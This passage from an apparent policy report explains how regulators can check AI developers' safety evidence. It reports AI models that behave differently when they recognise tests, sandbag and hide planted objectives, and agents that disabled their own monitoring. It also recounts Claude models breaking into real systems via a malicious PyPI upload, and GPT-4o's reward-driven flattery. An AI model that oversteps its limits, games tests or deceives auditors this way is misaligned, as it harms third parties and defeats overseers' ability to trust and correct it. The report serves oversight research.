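McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen as a warning about safety evidence from manufacturers. Its diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then ran the emissions controls at full strength. In ordinary driving, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

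Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring cars' emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, had commissioned them to find out how clean American diesel cars were in normal use. They drove three cars fitted with portable equipment through cities, on motorways and in the mountains. The two Volkswagens' emissions were far above the limit, while a BMW's mostly stayed within it.

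The researchers' results, published in 2014, didn't show why the emissions were so high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the cars again and still found too much pollution. American regulators then made clear that they wouldn't approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. Withholding approval got the regulators an explanation that more measurements might not have given them.

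Regulators needed a test that Volkswagen's software couldn't recognise as a test. More of the usual laboratory tests wouldn't have helped, because the equipment was measuring correctly. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software to detect tests, whereas a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

### Testing what customers use

Meta, Google and Volkswagen did very different things, and only Volkswagen is known to have built a device to cheat. But each company relied on test results that did not describe the product its customers got.

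| Case | What the company tested | What customers got | How outsiders found out | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Many private versions, including one tuned for conversation | A different version | They traced anonymous models on the Arena and compared versions | Get all versions and scores; retest the version on sale |
| Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro, in the evaluations Google first cited | An update that apparently ran on a newer model | They asked for the missing safety results, then read Google's next announcement | Match version numbers; repeat risk tests after a large jump in ability |
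| Volkswagen | Cars with emissions controls at full strength | The same cars with the controls turned down | They measured cars on the road | Measure the product in ordinary use |

Tallow's filing says that the company deploys the same model it tested, and all three checks would test that claim. A digital fingerprint could tie the test report to a particular set of weights, and statistical tests can help show which model a live service is running. Neither method would have caught Volkswagen's cheating, because its cars carried the same software in the laboratory and on the road.

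The official can begin by opening an ordinary customer account and asking a new set of questions through it. This needs only black-box access and no help from Tallow. Tallow could easily recognise a thousand questions in an hour from a government address as a test, so the account should be in a name that Tallow won't connect with the regulator, and the questions should arrive at a normal pace, mixed with requests about parcels and refunds.

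Examining conversations that have already happened is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. The online shops that use Tallow Assist may keep records of what customers asked and how the model replied. Where the law allows, the official could ask several shops for last month's conversations, have them remove customers' personal details, and grade a random sample of 1,000. Any failures would come from real requests in their usual proportions, and Tallow couldn't have prepared for the sample because the model had already answered.

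## When a model behaves differently under test

Language models, like Volkswagen's cars, can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Tallow could therefore test the right version of its model, report the results accurately, and still give the regulator a wrong idea of how the model behaves with customers.

Even if a model can easily tell a test from real use, the results are valid as long as it behaves the same way in both. An official therefore needs to know how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Developers have published more about recognition than about its effect on behaviour.

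### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to find out whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them about examples of both. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models questions about each transcript, such as whether the request seemed to come from a genuine need. For each model, a transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

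They summarised the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model did best. Needham and colleagues built an earlier benchmark of this kind in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the highest scores among its nine models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model takes a series of actions.

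These figures depend heavily on the method. A set of questions chosen for one model lowered another's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. The scores also varied with which model wrote the "real" transcripts. An official shouldn't use such figures to compare two developers unless both used the same transcripts and chose their questions with equal care.

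Asking a model whether it is being tested puts the idea of a test into its input, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also assume that the model answers honestly, which they didn't test.

Reading a model's written reasoning gives something closer to a lower limit on how often it recognises a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing, so a low count may only mean that it rarely mentions tests.

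Sometimes a model mentions being tested so often that the developer abandons the test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld the full results of a test suite covering behaviour such as blackmail. The suite used many variants of three scenarios, and the model had recognised all three. Anthropic was right to distrust the results, but an official should still ask for them, because any failures would be informative.

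With white-box access, a developer can also check the model's activations for signs that it recognizes a test. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model responded well, repeatedly directing the user towards other people and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". In other transcripts, the model misbehaved even though the tool's output suggested that it had taken the situation to be fake. Anthropic mostly chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so these examples don't show how common either pattern is.

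Anthropic's November card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, reports that a judge model found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no information about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. That is a serious omission, since 43% could describe a model that becomes slightly more cautious in tests or one that hides its worst behaviour.

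### How much behaviour changes

Researchers can measure the effect by finding a pattern in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from real use, strengthening or weakening it while the model works, and comparing how the model behaves. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. The method requires white-box access, and the pattern may also represent something else, such as whether a story is fictional.

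Anyone with black-box access can try a cruder version by telling the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports trying this in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one sentence, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% and Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. The work covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model would have recognised the test without it.

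Awareness of being tested can also make it hard to tell whether safety training has worked. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. But the models often became more aware that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

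The same doubt applies to the results of a newer test, which OpenAI built after the break-in at Hugging Face to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warned in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that readers should weigh the absence of failures in its alignment tests alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. The 0% figure appeared in the product announcement, so a reader could easily miss that warning.

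### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers use the term sandbagging for a model doing worse than it can, and the worry is that a model might do this in tests of dangerous abilities. Britain's AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

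Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Mythos 5.1 by having a grader model read 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of it. This method would catch a model that wrote about its plan or made strange mistakes. It would be much less likely to catch a model that could hide what it was doing, and OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to. An official could ask whether the developer also tried fine-tuning the model on correct answers. If the model's test score rises sharply after a handful of examples, it probably had the ability already.

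### What a pass is worth

Seth and Sankarapu's objection to behavioural tests for hidden objectives applies to any tendency a model can conceal. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much concealment weakens the evidence from a passed test.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that Tallow's model misleads customers when the shop would profit. A model without this tendency passes the test 99% of the time. A model with it recognises the test 90% of the time and then behaves well, and otherwise passes half the time. Its overall pass rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. The probability that a model has the tendency, given that it passed, is:

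(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.8%

The pass lowered the official's estimate of the probability that the model has the tendency from 5% to 4.8%. If models with the tendency passed exactly as often as the others, the estimate would not have changed. A failure would have raised it from 5% to about 21%, so the test is still worth running.

Running more tests helps only if the model doesn't recognise them. The table shows the probability after one pass and after ten, for a model that recognises either all of the tests or none of them.

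| Chance that a model with the tendency recognises the tests | Probability of the tendency after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 0% | 2.6% | under 0.01% |

In the top row, ten passes are even weaker evidence of safety than one, because a harmless model will occasionally fail one of ten tests, while a harmful model that recognises them all never will. In the bottom row, ten passes make it nearly certain that the model is harmless. The official won't know which row applies, although auditors can get some idea by planting a bad tendency in a model and testing whether they can find it.

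### Making tests harder to recognise

The table suggests that making tests even somewhat more realistic would be valuable, but developers have found this difficult. Anthropic acknowledges that flaws in its simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is being tested, and that it has limited coverage of very long tasks. UK AISI wrote in May 2026 that current oversight largely works, but partly because models have only a limited ability to game tests, and that limit may not last.

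Developers can also build tests from real usage. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks avoid the contrived stories that can reveal a test. But if the record includes another model's replies, these may look out of place. Li and colleagues studied a method in which the new model rewrites the last few messages of a real conversation. Even after it rewrote nine messages, the scores still depended on which model had produced the original. Ordinary usage also contains few of the extreme situations that a safety test most needs to cover.

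Comparing behaviour before and after release avoids most of these problems, because the developer doesn't have to simulate real use. It can also reveal behaviour that is too rare for tests to find. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, while ten million real conversations would contain about ten cases. The developer has to score both sets in the same way and compare similar requests, or a difference may only reflect what customers asked. This evidence also arrives only after people have begun relying on the model.

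Measurements of a model's internals can provide evidence before release, but they aren't reliable enough to replace the other methods. Anthropic warns that its tool for describing activations can produce false descriptions, and it treats a finding as meaningful when a second tool identifies the same concept. For a regulator without white-box access, comparing the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use is probably the most useful method, since an official can check the comparison against customers' own records.

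### When the model took real systems for a simulation

A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. Anthropic reported three of the incidents in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and found the fourth in August.

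In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model then used to get into a security company's live database.

At first Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that everything was simulated. In September, it published a longer review saying it should not have relied so much on what the models wrote. Its researchers had shown each piece of evidence from the incident, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

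The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of them. When the researchers added an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet, the model no longer used the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

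The replays started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, which may have made bad behaviour more likely. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos 5 misbehaved only because it thought it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, though it usually continued when the researchers replayed the incident.

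Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. The company has since built one. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that the setting was simulated.

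An official shouldn't discount that 30% just because a developer says the models knew nothing was at stake. Mythos 5 had written much the same thing while it was attacking real systems. The developer would have to show that the model reliably stops when the setting is real, including when the signs are mixed.

### What a filing should say about evaluation awareness

A regulator should require the following for each important test of how a model behaves.

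| The filing should state | Why the official needs it |
|---|---|
| How often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and how the developer measured this | A count from written reasoning will probably be lower than one from asking |
| How the results changed when the developer made the model more or less aware of the test | Recognition matters only if it affects behaviour |
| What the instructions said about the setting, and which real systems the model could reach | A model may misbehave because it takes the setting for a simulation |
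| Whether training used similar tests or discouraged the model from mentioning them | The model may have learned the test, or learned to keep quiet about it |
| Any results the developer withheld because the model recognised the test | Failures remain informative |
| When the developer will compare the results with real use | Some differences appear only after release |

The regulator shouldn't set a limit on how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. Developers could meet the limit by measuring less carefully or by training the model not to mention tests, and either would make the filing less informative. For tests of dangerous abilities, the filing should also explain how the developer checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

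Tallow could provide the main figures in a few sentences:

> We ran 500 simulated refund conversations twice, once as written and once with an added sentence saying they were a test. The model discouraged a valid refund in 8% of the first set and 2% of the second. In 31% of the first set, it wrote that it might be in a test, and in those conversations the rate was 3%. We did not examine its activations.

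The official can work out from these figures that the model discouraged about 10% of refunds in the conversations where it didn't mention a test. The rate among real customers could well be even higher, because the model may have recognised some of those conversations as tests without mentioning it.

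## Checking whether the model learned its declared purpose

Suppose Tallow's model does discourage about one valid refund request in ten, although Tallow never intended it to. The official then has to work out what the model learned in place of its declared purpose.

Sometimes the reward causes a model to learn something other than its declared purpose, as it would if Tallow rewarded short conversations. Conversation length is only a proxy for whether the customer got the right help, which is harder to measure. In other cases the reward is correct but the training examples are ambiguous. If every customer who asked for a refund during training deserved one, a model that grants all refunds earns the same score as one that checks the policy first.

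A model with a faulty reward keeps scoring well on the developer's own measure, so the developer needs a different measure to notice the problem. The developer also needs to test the model in different situations, because a model that learned from ambiguous examples scores well only until circumstances change.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the effect of ambiguous examples with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an AI agent by giving it 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched their intention exactly. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they put it somewhere else, the agent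 generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

The agent's developers could truthfully have written in a filing that they trained it to collect coins and that it did so reliably in their tests. Tests on another million levels with the coin at the end would have confirmed both statements.

The training levels already varied a good deal, but that didn't help because the coin's position stayed the same. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, reports that the agent also learned to find coins anywhere if training spread them over the rightmost fifth of the level. A similar agent in a maze was harder to correct. It had learned to look for cheese in the top right corner, and it still relied on the corner when training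 moved the cheese around a small area nearby. An official who reads that a developer used "diverse" training data should therefore ask whether the data varied the features, such as the coin's position, that a model could learn to follow instead of its declared purpose.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. But OpenAI had a problem with its reward, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

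OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

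Before the release, OpenAI's own tests of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to release the update.

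The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn them, so a sycophantic model would probably do well.

By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

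OpenAI didn't have to file anything that week. If it had, it could have written something like this (the text is invented, but follows OpenAI's account):

> We designed this update to make GPT-4o's personality more intuitive and effective. We trained the model with several reward signals, which now include users' ratings of its answers. The updated model generally did well in our behaviour tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Our published specification for the model discourages sycophancy.

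Every sentence would have been true, and a reader would probably have concluded that the model didn't flatter people. An official with only this text could still have asked which test measured sycophancy, and the true answer was none. The official could also have asked whether any tester had expressed doubts. A form with space only for scores would have left those doubts out.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A law that requires a new filing only for major changes could easily not cover an update like this.

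### Searching for an objective that someone planted

ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, but an objective that a model conceals would be much harder to find. Researchers don't know which released models have concealed objectives, if any do, so they plant objectives in test models and see whether auditors can discover them.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, by exploiting flaws in the scoring. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the original team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or include numbers with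 unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to resist attempts to make it reveal what it was doing.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the difference to access, because the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the other team could only query the model.

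The training data was valuable because it included the invented documents. An auditor who noticed an odd film recommendation could search the data for similar ones and come across a description of the bias. The team with black-box access could see only the odd behaviour. An out-of-place film recommendation and an unnecessary decimal place look unrelated, and the model had been trained not to explain the connection.

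Some black-box tricks got information out of the original model. One was to give it the start of a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour and have it continue the text. In 11.4% of samples, the continuation revealed something about the biases. This almost never worked in the replication, which used a different base model. Direct questioning failed too, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

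AI agents have since attempted the same task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent, with tools for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals, found the objective in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

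*AuditBench* covers more varied cases. It includes 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers made four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

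| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a method that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |

The three best methods are black-box, but an ordinary customer account may not allow any of them. An official with such an account would have got a result closer to the 35.5% in the first row.

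In *AuditBench*, white-box tools helped a little with the easier models and hardly at all with the rest, and they sometimes hindered the investigation. The honesty method, for instance, often led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the agent had no tool for searching the training data. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from 2025, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

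The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. These figures may overstate how well the agent would work for a regulator, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent was told to look for one. The experiment therefore couldn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

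For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. A human auditor, working from about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, sorted all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditing agent's own reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged clear sabotage in individual transcripts but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. An official should therefore ask a developer for the worst transcripts as well as the average scores.

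The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this was a fairly easy test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that auditors with only black-box access couldn't tell which models had been trained to underperform deliberately. It warns against deriving a detection rate from that experiment, because it involved ten models and a single team of auditors. It also warns that a method that works once the auditors know the answer might not have led them to it.

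### How well planted objectives represent natural ones

Planted objectives may be easier to find than those a model picks up by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour tends to change a small part of it in a detectable way. An objective that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model.

But the researchers also trained their models to hide, which could make them harder to audit. Nobody planted GPT-4o's flattery or the Claude models' password guessing, and both were fairly open. This is only mildly reassuring, because the cases people notice are bound to be the ones that a model didn't hide well.

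Creating planted objectives through training that might really happen can make them more realistic. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* takes this approach, studying misalignment that emerges when models learn to exploit flaws in their rewards. If a developer reports that its auditors find most planted objectives, the official should ask how it planted them and whether the auditors knew there was something to find.

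Tools that detect deception don't fully solve the problem either. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But a model that discourages refunds because training rewarded short conversations might not register as deceptive.

### Testing where the purpose and the proxy differ

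An official can look for this kind of mismatch without knowing anything about the model's internals. They first work out how the model would behave if it had learned its declared purpose. They then list other objectives that training might have encouraged and find situations in which those objectives would lead to different behaviour.

The best source for the list is a record of what the developer rewarded, including any changes since the previous version. Without that record, the official can consider what is easy to measure. For Tallow, that might be the length of a conversation or the customer's rating.

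| Situation | If the model helps within the shop's policy | If it ends conversations quickly | If it seeks high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple, valid refund request | Grants it | Grants it | Grants it |
| A valid request that requires six more questions | Asks them | Puts the customer off | Asks them |
| An angry customer with no right to a refund | Refuses and explains | Grants it | Grants it |
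| A customer who wrongly thinks the deadline has passed | Corrects the mistake | Agrees and says goodbye | Corrects the mistake |

Simple, valid requests can't show which of the three objectives the model learned, because all three lead to the same answer. Testing a thousand of them wouldn't help, just as a thousand CoinRun levels with the coin at the end wouldn't show whether an agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Requests that need more questions could reveal a preference for short conversations, and requests from angry customers could reveal either of the two proxy objectives.

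The official could change one detail at a time, for example by preparing 200 refund requests in two versions, one needing a single question and the other six. If the model puts off 4 customers in the short version and 20 in the long one, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons. If it puts off equally many in both, the length of the conversation probably isn't why it puts customers off.

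The official also has to check whether the model misunderstood the shop's refund policy. If it did, it needs better instructions or more training on policies rather than a different reward. A quick test is to show the model the same facts and ask whether the customer qualifies for a refund. If it usually answers correctly but still discourages the customer in conversation, a misunderstanding of the policy probably doesn't explain its behavior.

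These situations should look like ordinary use, since models may recognise contrived tests. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes having the model continue real coding sessions. The official could do the same with customers' conversations, stopping each one just before the refund decision and changing the relevant detail. Real materials can also improve tests that an AI writes. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent real instructions, tool descriptions and code, its score on a measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, though a model might still recognise many of the tests.

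The same method can help distinguish between two explanations of past behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't determined whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. An agent that merely reads too much into instructions should be about as willing to switch off a backup as a monitor, so a test could compare how readily the agents do each.

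A model might please whoever is grading it so that it can pursue some other aim later. This possibility is especially hard to test because such a model would behave well in every row of the table. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from Apollo Research, describes this possibility and treats it as an open question whether models that seek reward are harder to align.

### Comparing the results with a published specification

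Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. An official can ask the developer which test covers each rule in it. This requires no access to the model, and in April 2025 it would have shown that OpenAI was missing a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI acknowledged after the rollback that it needed strong tests to back up its stated goals. It already had extensive tests for some parts of the specification, including privacy and forbidden content. An official should expect uneven coverage, with the best tests in areas where a failure is easy to define. It is much easier to score whether a model revealed a customer's address than whether it was sycophantic.

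A specification can also help settle what counts as a failure. Suppose Tallow's model refuses refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them, and those customers complain. If the specification tells the model to follow the shop's policy, the model did what Tallow wanted. If the specification also tells it to "keep customers happy", Tallow has to say which instruction takes priority. Otherwise Tallow could defend almost any result as intended.

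### Whether a model has an "objective"

Some readers will object that a language model has no objective, only a large collection of habits, and the CoinRun experiment gives this objection some support. The agent had two parts, one that chose its moves and one that estimated how well it was doing. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level, it did so in all 114 cases. But the part that estimated its progress gave the highest value to standing at the wall. The agent's behaviour suggested the objective "move right" and its estimates suggested "reach the wall", but neither suggested "reach the coin".

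Several objectives can fit the same behaviour. When an agent runs to the end of a level in the video game CoinRun, its behaviour is consistent with moving right or with heading for a tall wall. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation. They don't argue that the agent represented a goal internally and planned to achieve it.

They use a behavioural definition instead. An agent has learned the wrong goal if it earns little reward in a new setting but its path is more probable for something pursuing a goal than for something that isn't. For a path τ, they calculate the first probability by averaging over possible rewards R:

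p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is the probability given to each reward before seeing the path. They compare the result with a similar average over policies that pursue no goal. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings, so nobody could apply it directly to Tallow's model. But it usefully distinguishes a model that competently does the wrong thing from one that is just confused.

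A regulator needs to know whether describing a model's objective helps to predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet. It does for the planted objective in the auditing experiments. When Sheshadri and colleagues recreated this objective, they rewarded the model in training for exploiting all but five of the biases. The model had only read about those five, yet it learned to exploit them too. This could be predicted from the description "it tries to please the reward model", but not from a list of the habits the model had practised.

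The official can apply the same standard to Tallow. If the model discourages refunds only when they take a long time to process, the official can report that without using the word "objective". To support the broader claim that the model has learned to end conversations quickly, the official should make a new prediction, for example that it will also discourage customers with complicated delivery complaints. If it handles those complaints properly, the finding should cover only refunds.

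## Gathering evidence without the developer's help

Tallow might dispute the finding about refunds and stop answering questions. The official could still buy the product, compare what Tallow has told different audiences, and hear from its staff and the shops that use its model. An official with the right legal powers could also demand records.

| Source of evidence | What it can show | Cost | What it misses |
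|---|---|---|---|
| Testing as a customer | How the product behaves now | Small fees, plus time to grade answers | Models that aren't on sale |
| Statistical comparison of outputs | Whether the model differs from a reference or has changed | Often under $1 per test | What changed, and whether it matters |
| Other documents | Contradictions between a company's statements | A few days of reading | Mistakes the company repeats everywhere |
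| Whistleblowers | What staff know and the filing omits | Little, but nobody can schedule it | Problems no employee has noticed |
| Compulsory demands | Internal records and testimony | Lawyers and months of work | Anything nobody wrote down or remembers |
| Incidents | What a model did outside its permitted limits | Someone has already suffered harm | Incidents nobody detects or reports |

### Testing as a customer

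An official who buys access should spread the questions over different hours, days, accounts and languages, because a service can vary without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 questions will hit it. But if the fault occurs only during the busiest hours, 300 questions sent on a quiet morning may all miss it.

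The official should also buy access to the model directly from the developer. "Shadow APIs" are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 endpoints (addresses where software can send requests to a model) at three of these services. Eleven failed an identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of a set of medical questions right through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores through resellers were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly double, so an official who tested through a reseller could wrongly clear or accuse a developer.

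Even when evaluators buy access directly, a missing answer can be hard to interpret. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter may have caught the request, the model may have declined it, or the interface may have cut the answer short.

Safety testing can also get a customer banned, since testers often have to ask for things that the terms of service forbid. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A government may be able to override such terms by law, but regulators also rely on academics and nonprofits, who can't. Longpre and colleagues also report, from their own experience and conversations with peers, that some researchers chose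 milder topics and shared findings only with close contacts. If that is common, a lack of published problems is weaker evidence of a model's safety than it appears.

Researchers and advocates have asked AI developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

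Developers can reasonably object that someone looking for weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or nonprofits vet people, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vetting seems workable for established institutions, though it would be less helpful to someone testing alone.

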